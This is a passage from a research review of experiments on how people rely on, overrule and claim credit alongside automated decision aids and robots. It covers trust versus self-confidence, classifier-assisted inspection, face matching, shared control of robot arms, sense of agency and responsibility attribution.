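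De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) studied a similar choice in route planning. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that the difference between people's trust in the system and their self-confidence predicted very well whether they chose manual or automatic control, but that people also had a basic tendency to trust their own abilities over the system's.

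Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) found the same preference in three visual detection experiments with nearly 275 students in total. In questionnaires the students favored automated aids over human ones, but during the task they were more likely to underuse the automated aids. Dzindolet and colleagues explain this by assuming that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines don't make mistakes. This would make a machine look better than a human helper beforehand, but worse after its first error.

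A later experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, fits this explanation less well. Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an automated aid in a simulated warehouse was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for everyone. People told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% came closer to the truth. If high expectations made errors more damaging, the 90% group should have become the most pessimistic. The 75% group's underestimates also suggest that telling people a machine's true success rate may not be enough to make them believe it.

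### Overconfidence or low trust

People might underuse a good machine because they overrate themselves or because they underrate the machine. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*.

Eighty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors. For each product, they saw a picture containing vertical bars and decided whether to pass or reject the product. Bar lengths tended to differ between sound and faulty products, but the ranges overlapped. Half the products were faulty. Students gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each wrong one, and each point was a ticket in a cash lottery.

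After some practice, the students judged 60 pictures alone and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 5. They then practiced with an aid that displayed either "Sort out" or "Pass" under each picture, rated their trust in it from 1 to 5, and judged 200 more pictures with its help. Half the students had a strong aid that was right 90% of the time, and the other half had a weak aid that was right 70% of the time. Everyone received feedback during practice, but in the main blocks only half of each group learned after each decision whether it was right.

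Working alone, the students had an average detection sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.79, between the weak aid's 1.05 and the strong aid's 2.6. The table converts sensitivities into approximate percentages of correct decisions, assuming that misses and false alarms are equally common. The last row is a calculation of the best a student could do if the aid's mistakes were unrelated to her own.

| Correct decisions | With the weak aid | With the strong aid |
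|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 81% | 81% |
| Aid alone | 70% | 90% |
| Student and aid, no feedback | 79% | 84% |
| Student and aid, with feedback | 79% | 89% |
| Best possible combination | 84% | 92% |

Without feedback, students with the strong aid did not do significantly better than students working alone, and would have gained about six points by copying the aid. With feedback, they did nearly as well as the aid. Students with the weak aid did slightly but significantly worse than they had alone, and feedback didn't help them.

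The ratings give only limited support to either explanation. Students rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 3.4 and their trust in the strong aid at 3.35, although the aid made only about half as many mistakes as they did. These similar ratings suggest that students had too much confidence in themselves or too little trust in the aid, but don't show which. Students may even have misjudged neither, since such ratings don't correspond to specific success rates.

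Students' confidence in themselves had no detectable relation to how much they followed the aid. If people relied on whichever they rated higher, themselves or the aid, confident students should have followed it less. Students with the weak aid rated their trust in it at only 2.5 on average, well below their confidence in themselves, but still followed it to some extent. Feedback made students follow the aids more without raising their trust in them. Confidence was also higher with feedback, though by then the students were rating decisions they had made with the aid's help.

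Trust did correlate modestly with following the aid when it recommended passing a product (0.31), and with the accuracy of the student and aid together (0.32). However, these correlations combine the students who had the strong aid with those who had the other one. Students with the strong aid trusted it more, followed it more and did better, which could produce a correlation even if trust made no difference within either group.

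Wiczorek and Meyer argue that students should have ignored the weak aid, and call its use misuse. This is too strict if the aid's mistakes were unrelated to the students' own, because a weak aid could then still help them decide close cases. The table's last row shows a possible gain of about three points over working alone.

The students' cutoffs for rejecting a product also suggest that they didn't greatly over-rely on the weak aid. A student with average sensitivity should shift her cutoff in the direction the aid recommends by about 0.5 standard deviations for the weak aid and about 1.2 for the strong one. With the weak aid, students shifted by 0.5 after "Sort out" and 0.2 after "Pass" without feedback, and by 0.6 and 0.5 with feedback. With the strong aid, they shifted by 0.8 and 0.6 without feedback, which is too little, and by 1.1 and 1.2 with feedback, which is about right.

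On average, students gave the weak aid roughly the weight it deserved but still lost accuracy. They may have looked at the bars less carefully once they had help, or become tired over 200 pictures. The averages could also hide some students who followed the aid too much and others who followed it too little. If any of these explanations is right, counting how often people follow a machine can miss part of the harm it does.

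Wiczorek and Meyer came to doubt that overconfidence was the main cause. They suggest that students treated the task as teamwork. Someone in charge of a task who is given an assistant may feel that she ought both to contribute and to use the assistant, whatever their relative skill. They point to similar behavior in research on advice between people, in which experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice, and even novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they received. This would explain why students neglected the strong aid and also why they used the weak one. But the experiment didn't test the idea, because every student had the same responsibility for the decisions.

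### Believing the machine is better and overruling it anyway

Asking people for percentages avoids the problem with the ratings. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 people in the United States decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 after seeing the answer of a simulated face recognition system. The system was right on 38 of the second 40 pairs, and participants were told it was 95% accurate. The researchers included only people who could recall this figure at the end.

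Before starting, participants estimated on average that they would get 71.9% of the pairs right. After doing the task alone, they lowered the estimate to 64.2%. They had scored 82.2%, so they underrated themselves by 10 points beforehand and by 18 points afterward. They received no feedback on their answers, so a pair that looked hard could feel like a mistake even when they had answered it correctly.

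They also underrated the system, estimating its accuracy at 88% on average. But they underrated themselves more, so they overestimated the system's lead over them, putting it at about 24 percentage points when it was about 13. Only 25 of the 160 thought they were better than the system at matching faces.

Given such beliefs, most participants following the takeover rule would copy the system's answer unless they had a special reason to doubt it. Participants averaged 91.3% with the system's help, much better than their score without it but 3.7 points below the 95% they would have scored by leaving the system alone.

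The published averages indicate where those points went. On average, participants corrected about 1.1 of the system's two mistakes and overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct answers. They therefore relied on it too much for some of the 40 pairs and too little for others. Both errors come from poor resolution, meaning that participants couldn't tell well enough which of the system's answers to doubt.

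Trust changed the balance between these errors. Participants who said they trusted the system correctly answered an average of 1.06 of the two pairs it got wrong, compared with 1.33 for those who didn't. On comparable pairs without the system's answer, both groups had answered about 1.55 correctly. Participants who trusted the system still improved more overall, because its answers were usually right.

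The more participants' trust in the system exceeded their self-confidence, the more of their possible improvement they tended to achieve with its help, with a correlation of 0.32. This supports the trust-minus-confidence model more than Wiczorek and Meyer's results do, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Participants' self-confidence ratings had no significant correlation with their accuracy, whether they gave them before or after the unaided task.

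Participants also seemed to expect that their own involvement would make the results worse than the system's alone. Before using the system, they predicted an average score of 81.5% with its help, and 79% of them predicted a score below the 95% they could have had by copying its answers. Carragher and colleagues can't say whether these people planned to overrule correct answers or didn't consider what 95% implied.

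Thirty-seven participants scored higher than the system, and 15 of them got every pair right. They tended to be already good at matching faces. The test had only 40 pairs and the system made only two errors, so luck probably decided some of these scores. It would take a longer test to show who could outperform the system consistently.

These results don't fit a general rule that people overrate themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer cite research in which people overestimate their performance more on difficult tasks than on easy ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues say that people overestimate themselves especially when a task appears easy. Both can be true, because a hard task can look easy. In the face test, however, participants thought they had done badly, even though they scored better than the people its developers had tried it on.

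### Predicting when the machine will fail

When a robot reaches a narrow gap, its operator has to judge whether it is about to fail. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli et al., 2023) studied this kind of prediction with 119 students and a video game in which a player lands a spaceship between two flags. The students first played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human, each stopped between halfway and three-quarters of the way through, and predicted whether the landing would succeed. Correct predictions could earn them money, and they received no feedback during the task.

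The researchers chose the recordings so that the AI and the human each succeeded on 60% of landings. The human tended to steady the craft above the flags and then descend, while the AI, which had learned over many games, tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground between them.

Students predicted about 67% of the human's landings correctly but only about 58% of the AI's. Someone who always answered "success" would have been right 60% of the time. The difference was the same whether or not students knew who was flying, so it probably came from the AI's unfamiliar way of flying rather than from prejudice against machines. Students believed they had predicted both pilots about equally well.

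Suppose these students had been able to take over and had done so whenever they expected the AI to fail. Based on the figures for students who knew who was flying, they would have taken over in about 45 of every 100 landings. The AI would have landed successfully by itself in about 23 of those 45. That is a success rate of about 52%, not much lower than its overall 60%, so the students would have chosen when to take over only slightly better than chance. If they had taken over from the human pilot in the same way, the pilot would have landed successfully in about 41% of those cases.

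Takeovers this poorly targeted help only if the person taking over succeeds more than half the time. The students had landed 10.5% of their own attempts, and most had never landed. If they did no better after taking over in midair, their interventions would have reduced the AI's success rate from 60% to about 42%.

Skill at the game didn't make students better at predicting either pilot, but it did make them more confident that they could. Students whose own landing rate was 10 percentage points higher estimated their share of correct predictions about 2 points higher. Few students could land the craft, so the experiment provides little evidence about real experts. But it suggests that an operator who has become a skilled driver may wrongly feel that she has also learned to tell when the robot needs intervention.

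### When people rely too much

Over-reliance is clearest when the machine is no better than the person. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 adults searched sonar images for mines, sometimes with an aid that drew a box around anything it classed as a mine. The aid was right on 83% of images. Without it, participants were right on 70% in their first block and 84% in their second, after more practice. With it, they were right on 81% or 82%, depending on whether it was set to give fewer or more false alarms. Two judges of nearly equal skill who make different mistakes should be able to do better together than either does alone, but these pairs did slightly worse.

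The difference of two or three points is small and, measured as sensitivity, was statistically significant only when the aid gave many false alarms. Participants who didn't know that the aid's false alarm rate had changed were more willing to report a mine when the aid reported more of them. Those who were told about the rate trusted the aid more and kept a steadier cutoff for reporting a mine, but they were no better at finding mines.

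Zhang and colleagues had 36 students classify shapes as closer to a circle or an ellipse, with suggestions from two aids, one right 82% of the time and the other 50%. The 50% aid was no better than guessing, but students answered more slowly with it than with no aid. When the 82% aid was wrong, four students misclassified more than half of the hard shapes. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the four weren't engaging with the task and excluded them from the analysis. These students may equally have been the ones who relied on the aid the most, in which case the remaining results understate over-reliance.

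The figures below compare these experiments and an earlier face-matching experiment that Carragher and colleagues reanalyzed. In that earlier experiment, 101 people used a system that was right 97.6% of the time. Contributions are in percentage points.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together | Person's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, weak aid, no feedback | 81% | 70% | 79% | +9 |
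| Sonar mines | 84% | 83% | 81–82% | −2 to −1 |
| Bars, strong aid, no feedback | 81% | 90% | 84% | −6 |
| Bars, strong aid, feedback | 81% | 90% | 89% | −1 |
| Faces, earlier experiment | 76% | 98% | 85% | −13 |
| Faces, later experiment | 82% | 95% | 91% | −4 |

In every row, the person and machine together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. People's interference lowered performance when the machine was much better, and the machine's input lowered it when the machine was worse. Much of the apparent conflict between studies may therefore come from differences in the quality of their machines. If people give some weight to both their own judgment and the machine's, almost regardless of which is better, experiments will find too little reliance on excellent machines and too much on poor ones.

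Checking whether a person and an aid together do as well as the better of the two is a lenient test, because a good combination should beat both. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley applied a stricter test to explain why people using decision aids do worse than an ideal combination of the two judgments would. They gave people an aid that was right 93% of the time and compared the joint results with seven statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions.

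Visible errors lead people to rely too little on automation. Zhang and colleagues report that a machine's failures on easy tasks damage trust and reliance more than failures on difficult ones, because people notice them. This could matter a great deal for robots, because an operator who sees one hesitate at an open doorway may conclude that it can't be trusted on a rock pile either, even if it handles rock piles well. How often false alarms occur seems to matter less than one might expect, at least over a short session. In the sonar experiment, doubling the rate from 12% to 24% did not significantly change trust.

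Heavy workload and time pressure, however, often lead people to rely more on automation, partly to save effort, though this doesn't always improve their results, according to Zhang and colleagues. They cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which an aid offset some of the harm from time pressure, but people with the aid still did worse than the aid alone. Higher stakes can reverse the effect. In a visual search experiment by Schwark and colleagues, people used an aid more when told the task was difficult, whether or not it was, but relied more on themselves when the supposedly difficult tasks carried higher rewards. An operator might therefore leave routine driving to the robot but take the joystick at the most important gap, even if the robot's advantage there is just as large.

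Feedback helped Wiczorek and Meyer's students use the strong aid more profitably, but not the weak one. The form of the choice may also matter. People can accept some of a machine's advice and keep the final say, while the operators of the pasteurization plant had to hand over control. Having to hand over control doesn't always lead people to keep it, though, since Mangalindan and colleagues' participants faced the same choice and sent the robot too often.

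### From screens to robots

These experiments are good evidence that people can misuse a machine even when they know how good it is, but weaker evidence of how large a robot operator's error would be. Most participants were students or other novices, worked for about an hour or less, and had little to lose. Training might improve an operator's judgment, or only increase her confidence, as skill did in the landing game.

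A robot operator has less information than even the students who worked without feedback, because those students saw the machine's answer every time, while an operator who takes over can't see what the robot would have done.

The laboratory tasks also carried only a small penalty for wrongly overruling the automation. A student who wrongly rejected a "Pass" lost ten points and moved on to the next picture. A robot operator who takes over needlessly also has less attention for the other robots, so the same rate of mistakes would do more harm to a robot team's performance.

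A person with her own source of information can add more than one who has only the machine's data. Carragher and colleagues note that people and face recognition systems tend to make mistakes on the same pairs of faces. A robot operator often has the same problem because she looks through the robot's cameras, and dust that hides a ledge from the robot's planner may hide it from her too. When she has information that the robot can't get, such as where the missing people were working, she may contribute more than any participant in these experiments could.

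Failures were also far more common in the landing game than they would be for a good robot. Suppose a robot fails at one gap in twenty, and its operator recognizes failures and successes as accurately as the students in Kandul and colleagues' experiment did with the AI. She would make about thirteen needless takeovers for every necessary one. A real operator would probably learn to expect fewer failures and intervene less often, but unless she also became better at recognizing failures, she would miss more of the gaps where the robot was stuck.

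## Laboratory experiments on judging one's own share of a joint result

An operator looking back on a mission has to judge how much of the result was due to her. Most experiments on choosing between manual and automatic control don't measure this judgment. To check its accuracy, researchers need a task in which person and machine both affect the outcome, and a measure of how much the person contributed. Douer and Meyer ran two such experiments, using their measure of the person's unique share.

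### Sorting rectangles with a classifier

In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played factory quality inspectors. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle. Defective items, which made up 40% of the total, tended to be taller than sound ones, but the heights overlapped. A small square turned red if an automatic classifier labeled the item defective and green if it labeled the item sound. The students then accepted or rejected each item and immediately learned whether they were right. They earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a sound item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

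The researchers controlled how accurate both the students and the classifiers were. For half the students, the heights overlapped so much that their detection sensitivity (*d′*) was 1, or about 69% correct decisions. For the other half, *d′* was 2.3, or about 87% correct. Every student worked with a weak classifier (*d′* of 1) and a strong one (*d′* of 2.3), judging 50 practice items and 50 scored items with each.

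The table compares the shares that ideal users would have had with the shares the students took. Its last column gives the student's estimated contribution in percentage points of correct decisions, calculated from the sensitivities.

| Student's *d′* | Classifier's *d′* | Ideal share | Measured share | Best joint *d′* | Measured joint *d′* | Student's contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
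| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.1 | +2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.3 | 2.0 | −3 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 2.3 | 2.1 | +16 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 2.6 | +3 |

Students came fairly close to the ideal share except when weak students worked with the strong classifier. Their ideal share was 0.12, but they took 0.46. Together with the classifier they reached a *d′* of 2.0, while the classifier alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the colored square.

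Weak students overruled the strong classifier on less evidence than they should have required. A red square was about seven times as likely for a defective item as for a sound one. Defective items were rarer than sound ones, but mistakes about them mattered more, and in this task the two effects canceled out. A student should therefore have accepted an item after a red square only if its height favored a sound item by more than seven to one, and rejected an item after a green square only if its height favored a defective one by the same margin. Douer and Meyer repeated this condition in their second experiment and calculated the students' cutoffs separately for each color. On average, students required odds of less than three to one from their own evidence before overruling the classifier.

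Excessive overruling doesn't explain the whole loss. Strong students with the weak classifier adjusted their cutoffs by the right amount but still reached a *d′* of only 2.1, when 2.3 was possible. Judging height by eye may have added errors. If so, the weak students were weaker than the researchers assumed and should have overruled the strong classifier even less.

Douer and Meyer conclude that the weak students overestimated their own ability relative to the classifier's. The students' ratings only partly support this. On a 1-to-7 scale, weak students rated their own ability to tell sound items from faulty ones at 4.5 on average, while students as a whole rated the strong classifier at 5.4. Most weak students therefore probably knew that the classifier was better. They may have underestimated how much better it was, or they may have wanted to play a part in the task, as Wiczorek and Meyer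 suggested about their own students. Either would produce the same cutoffs.

### How accurately students described their share

After working with each classifier, students rated how much they had used its indications, how much they had relied on it more than on their own detection ability, and whether they could have done about as well without it. Douer and Meyer combined the answers into one score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning a larger role for the student.

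Weak students gave themselves 4.3 with the weak classifier and 2.5 with the strong one. Strong students gave themselves 4.9 and 3.9. The four conditions rank in the same order by these scores as by measured share. Across the six average scores from both experiments, the correlation between reported and measured share was 0.94. Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their contribution "quite accurately".

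This is good evidence that students knew when their share was larger or smaller, but weak evidence that they knew its size, because Douer and Meyer rescaled both measures before comparing them, which removes any difference in overall level. If a score of 1 meant no share and 7 meant a full share, the weak students' score of 2.5 with the strong classifier would translate to 0.25, about half their actual share. By this conversion, students underrated their share in all four conditions. But they may not have used the scale this way, so the experiment can't show whether they reported too much or too little.

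The questions also did not cover the student's contribution, meaning whether the classifier would have done as well without her. A weak student could correctly report that she had mostly followed the strong classifier but had often used her own judgment, without realizing that her judgment had made the results worse. People can therefore intervene too much and still describe their share correctly. Similarly, an operator may be right that she drove the robot for a third of the mission, even if the robot would have explored more by itself.

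Douer and Meyer also analyzed what the reported shares were based on. In the first experiment, about 71% of the condition's effect on these reports was mediated by the student's opinion of the classifier, her opinion of herself and her measured share. Her opinion of the classifier accounted for half of this indirect effect, and her measured share for less than a third. In the second experiment, opinion of the classifier accounted for about three quarters of a similar indirect effect. Students seem to have judged their share mainly from their opinion of the classifier rather than by keeping track of what they did. The analysis can't prove this, because students gave their opinions and reported their shares on the same questionnaire, so one answer may have influenced another.

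If people do use this shortcut, it works only when they have less influence over the result with a better machine, as in this experiment. An operator who thinks highly of her robot but keeps taking the joystick could report too small a share, and one who thinks poorly of a robot that did nearly all the work could report too large a share.

### A classifier that raises too many alarms

The second experiment tested whether a person's share depends on how a machine is set as well as how good it is. All 30 students were weak judges, and both classifiers had a *d′* of 2.3. One used the same balanced cutoff as before. The other was set to let almost no defective items through, so it flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of sound ones. Items were defective only about half the time when it showed red, and sound 99% of the time when it showed green.

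An ideal user's share rises from 0.12 with the balanced classifier to 0.73 with the cautious one, because the cautious classifier's red squares give her little information and appear for about 80% of items. The students' measured share rose from 0.43 to 0.85, and their reported share rose from 2.3 to 4.2, so they noticed that they were contributing more.

The students rated the cautious classifier's ability at 3.6, compared with 5.9 for the balanced one. The lower rating was understandable, because the two had the same sensitivity but only about 61% of the cautious classifier's indications were correct, compared with 87% for the balanced one. However, the students also mistakenly distrusted its green squares. They should have rejected an item after a green square only if their own evidence favored a defect by about 100 to one, but on average they did so at less than two to one. Green squares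 appeared only about ten times in each block of 50 items, so the students had little chance to learn how reliable the squares were.

A robot that often stops and asks for help it doesn't need may have a similar effect. Its operator would rightly consider many of its requests unnecessary, but she may also begin to doubt its reports that all is well.

### Actors and observers

An operator may judge her share differently than someone watching her work would. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the rectangle task with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair, the actor, made the decisions. The other, the observer, sat behind her and could see the rectangles, the classifier's indications, her choices and the results. All actors were weak judges, and each pair worked with both the weak and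 the strong classifier.

The actors' measured shares were 0.81 with the weak classifier and 0.49 with the strong one, compared with ideal shares of 0.69 and 0.12. The published averages suggest that, for every 100 items, actors with the weak classifier corrected about 14 of its mistakes and overturned about 15 of its correct answers, so their net contribution was close to zero. With the strong classifier, they corrected between four and five mistakes but overturned about ten correct answers, which lowered the proportion of correct decisions from 87% to about 81%.

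Both actors and observers recognized that the actor's share was smaller with the strong classifier, but observers saw a smaller difference. Actors rated their share at 4.5 with the weak classifier and 2.5 with the strong one, while observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. At the end, everyone rated which classifier the actor had relied on more, on a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant far more reliance on the strong one. Actors averaged 6.2 and observers 5.0.

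Douer and Meyer relate this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character or ability and give too little weight to their situation. Observers also had less information than actors. When an actor rejected an item after a red square, an observer couldn't tell whether she had followed the classifier or reached the same conclusion from the rectangle.

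Actors and observers also judged the weak classifier differently. Actors rated its ability at about 3.7 and their own at 4.3, although it was exactly as good as they were. Observers who saw the weak classifier first rated it at 5.0 and the actor at 4.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Observers who had already seen the strong classifier rated the weak one at only 3.6. Douer and Meyer suggest that actors took the classifier's errors as typical of it but did not judge their own errors this way. The observers' ratings are less certain than the difference between the actors' two ratings because there were only 15 pairs in each order.

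*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023), a related study of moral judgment, reports that people attribute responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. An operator and her manager may therefore sincerely disagree about whether the AI was responsible for a failed mission. Douer and Meyer warn that managers, who watch less closely than the observers did, may blame operators for accidents in which the operators were right to trust the machine. They mention finding such a tendency in a factory control room.

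### Shared control of a robot arm

It is harder to tell who did what in shared control than with a classifier, where the person always makes the final decision. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, studied shared control with a robot arm that picked up food. Twenty-three people without disabilities tried to position a fork above one of three bites on a plate. The robot then speared the bite and served it.

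Participants made five attempts with each of four methods of control. In teleoperation, they steered the arm themselves with a joystick that moved it in only two ways at a time, so they had to switch among three modes to use its full range of movement. In blending, software guessed which bite they wanted and added its own movements once it was confident. In the policy method, software helped from the start by making movements useful for any of the bites, such as turning the fork to point downward. In full autonomy, the robot chose a bite and made all the movements itself.

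Participants felt less in control with each step toward autonomy. Full autonomy was the fastest method, followed by the policy method, which had a slightly higher success rate, though the difference could be due to chance. Javdani and colleagues think participants compensated for small errors in the robot's estimate of where the food was. If so, they made corrections the robot could not have made alone, although the software sometimes pulled the fork back toward the wrong spot.

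In their comments, participants blamed the algorithm more often than themselves when the fork missed. Eight participants had at least one failure under full autonomy, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Nineteen had at least one failure under teleoperation, but only two commented on their own performance. Others complained that the system "seemed off for some reason", or blamed the joystick or their view of the plate.

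These figures don't necessarily show people blaming the machine unfairly. Under full autonomy, participants did nothing that could have caused a miss, so those who blamed the algorithm were right. Under teleoperation, the awkward joystick did contribute to the misses. The counts also include only comments that people chose to make, and someone who knew she had steered badly may not have mentioned it. The teleoperation figure therefore suggests that people are slow to blame themselves, but it doesn't measure how much of the blame they deserved.

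When participants shared control with the software, they didn't blame it for its failures, even when it had misaligned the fork. A small amount of control may be enough to stop people from attributing a machine's mistakes to the machine. If robot operators react the same way, those who steer only occasionally may not report their robots' faults reliably.

Participants could judge the software's help well when its timing made its role obvious. In blending, the software had low confidence about the person's goal 69% of the time, and it took 29 seconds on average to reach enough confidence to help. By then the participant had usually finished the hardest part, turning the fork. One participant's comment that "most of the hard work was done by me" was therefore fair.

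### Control that people want and control that they feel

People may take over from a robot because they value control, regardless of how much they think they contribute. Javdani and colleagues saw signs of this in an earlier experiment in which ten people with experience in robotics used an arm to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. The policy method was faster than blending and needed less joystick movement. Participants recognized that it was quick but felt less in control, and one disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". They tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (policy), though with so few people this preference was not statistically significant.

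Joystick records help explain why participants preferred different methods. Some who preferred the policy method let the software do most of the steering and only nudged the arm toward the right object. Those who preferred blending often steered against the software, apparently because they would have approached the object differently.

Javdani and colleagues cite a 2012 study of assistive robot arms by Kim and colleagues, in which users also preferred to have more control. Completion times in that study were indistinguishable, so having more control did not slow users down, as it would have in the grasping experiment. In the harder feeding task, participants preferred the policy method to blending, but on average they still ranked teleoperation above full autonomy, partly because full autonomy ignored which bite they wanted. The robot's success rate did not reflect whether a participant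 who wanted the marshmallow got it.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes an assistive arm that lets users set the level of help themselves, and questions the common assumption that people want more help whenever it improves performance. The paper also suggests estimating part of a user's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what happens, by comparing the user's commands with those the robot executes.

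That comparison can miss a lot, because people sometimes feel more in control when a machine ignores some of their commands. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, when the dot was already heading roughly towards the square, the computer secretly ignored key presses that would have turned it away. After each trial, students rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9.

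Longer delays reduced the feeling of control. At 400 and 700 milliseconds, however, students felt more in control with the hidden help than without it, even though the computer was discarding some of their commands. With the help, they also reached the square sooner. At 100 milliseconds, the help made no significant difference to their speed or their feeling of control. Wen and colleagues conclude that when people can't easily match their actions to the results, they infer how much control they had from how well the task went.

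*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on the sense of agency, describes evidence that people judge that they have more control when they perform better, even when they know that outside factors largely produced their performance.

Hidden help increased the students' feeling of control, while help in the robot arm experiments reduced it. One possible reason is that users of the arm could see it move without them. Another is that the computer in the dot task only removed mistaken commands and never added movements. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

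The dot experiment suggests a problem for teleoperation over a video link with long delays, where software may filter out dangerous commands. An operator who gets a robot through a gap with the software's help may feel that she drove well and become more self-confident because of something the software did. Wen and colleagues asked students only about control, so they did not test whether students also thought they had become more skilled.

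*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action* suggests preserving operators' sense of agency by letting them operate the equipment continuously while automation improves their performance, even if the output does not fully reflect what they do. This might keep operators alert, but it would also make it harder for them to learn what they contribute.

In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a system felt less morally responsible when they could select only one action than when they could select two, four or six, and the groups with more than one action did not differ significantly. Moral responsibility differs from contribution, and a person with six available actions doesn't necessarily improve the result more than a person with two. Still, the finding suggests that an operator may feel responsible once she has any real choice, even if that choice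 matters little.

### Claiming credit

A common view is that people take credit for successes and blame machines for failures. *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?* (Li, Cui and Hsieh, 2024) describes users of automation as prone to this self-serving bias, overestimating their own contributions to the team and underestimating the automation's. The paper assumes the bias exists and proposes to study its causes with a simulated self-driving car. It therefore states the hypothesis clearly but adds little evidence that operators overclaim.

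Overclaiming is easier to detect in all-human teams, because every member can report a share. In a 1979 study, Ross and Sicoly asked husbands and wives separately how responsible each was for various household activities. The two partners' answers usually added up to more than the whole, so at least one of them must have claimed too much. A robot doesn't report a share, so researchers who want to know whether its operator overclaims need to measure her contribution independently.

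The lack of such a measure limits the otherwise striking result of *Enhancing Team Performance with Transfer Learning During Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Learning* (Tsitos and Dagioglou, 2022). In the study, 17 people each worked with a learning program to move a robot arm to a target. The person used a keyboard to move the arm toward or away from their body, and the program moved it from side to side. Each pair played 150 games, with 30 seconds per game to bring the arm within a centimeter of the target at low speed. For about half the participants, the program learned from scratch. For the others, it sometimes borrowed moves from a program that had already trained with an expert for about ten hours. Participants did not know which program they had.

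A program that borrowed moves cut average training time from 73 minutes to 34. Dagioglou and Karkaletsis report in the magazine *ERCIM News* that participants with this program tended to rate their own contribution and improvement quite high without acknowledging the robot's contribution. The researchers had assigned people to programs at random, so the faster progress probably came from the program, and participants seem to have credited themselves with at least part of it.

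These results are tentative, partly because each group had only eight people after Tsitos and Dagioglou excluded one unusual pair. The four statements about the robot's contribution also did not all measure the same thing. They included "I was the most important team member on the team" and "The robot contributed equally to the team performance". Their internal consistency was 0.28, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. A participant could sensibly agree that the robot contributed equally and also that she had to carry the weight early on, when the program was still making random moves.

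The correct answer is also unclear. Each partner controlled only one direction, so neither could reach the target alone. If we measure a partner's contribution by what would have happened without it, the person and the program each contributed the entire success. By that measure, a participant who rated her own contribution high was right, but she would have been equally right to rate the robot's high. Her improvement could also have been real, because learning to steer is easier with a partner who moves predictably.

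Credit is harder to assign when several machines are involved and the result comes late. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, analyzed how 26 people played a naval battle game. Each player divided five aircraft between attack and defense over seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend, and another how many to send to attack. Players played six games and received a final score only at the end of each.

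Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defense and less on the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defense adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often kept their defensive strategy and attacked later the next time. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, since players changed the part of their strategy that had hurt their score less.

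This interpretation is based on what players did rather than on whom they said they blamed. Players who attacked later also kept more aircraft in reserve, a reasonable precaution after a heavy loss even if they blamed neither adviser. Still, an operator with several robots faces the same difficulty. If she learns only at the end of a mission that the team explored too little, she may correct the robot she remembers best rather than the one that lost the most time. Players also changed less after good games than after bad ones, so they could keep a poor strategy after a success that was due largely to luck.

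Parakh and Feigh also cite earlier research that doesn't fit a simple self-serving bias. People tended to share responsibility with AI for good outcomes but assign bad outcomes to one party, which was not consistently the AI.

### Giving the machine too much credit

Several experiments have found that people claim too little credit rather than too much. Self-doubting players in Williams, Yuh and Jain's penguin game seemed to credit the assistant for good rounds, and Carragher and colleagues' participants overestimated how much better the face recognition system was than they were. Both tasks left people unsure of their own skill, whereas the students who overruled the strong classifier received feedback after every item and could count their own successes.

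People can also give a robot credit it hasn't earned. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave more credit or blame to a robot that behaved autonomously than to one that did not, even when the autonomous behavior did not directly contribute to the task. Visible activity may therefore mislead people about who produced a result. In directed autonomy, the operator may only decide which cavern the robots explore first. Even if that decision leads to most of the discoveries, she may remember the mission as the robots' success.

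## Simulated missions in which people supervise and redirect robots

Researchers can run the same simulated mission with and without the operator's intervention to measure directly what the intervention contributed. Experiments with rectangles or photographs allow a similar comparison but leave out much of an operator's job, such as watching a robot cross unfamiliar ground, noticing that it is in trouble and deciding what to tell it. Simulated missions include these tasks, though the robot fails only where the researchers have arranged for it to.

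### One waypoint in each of four tunnels

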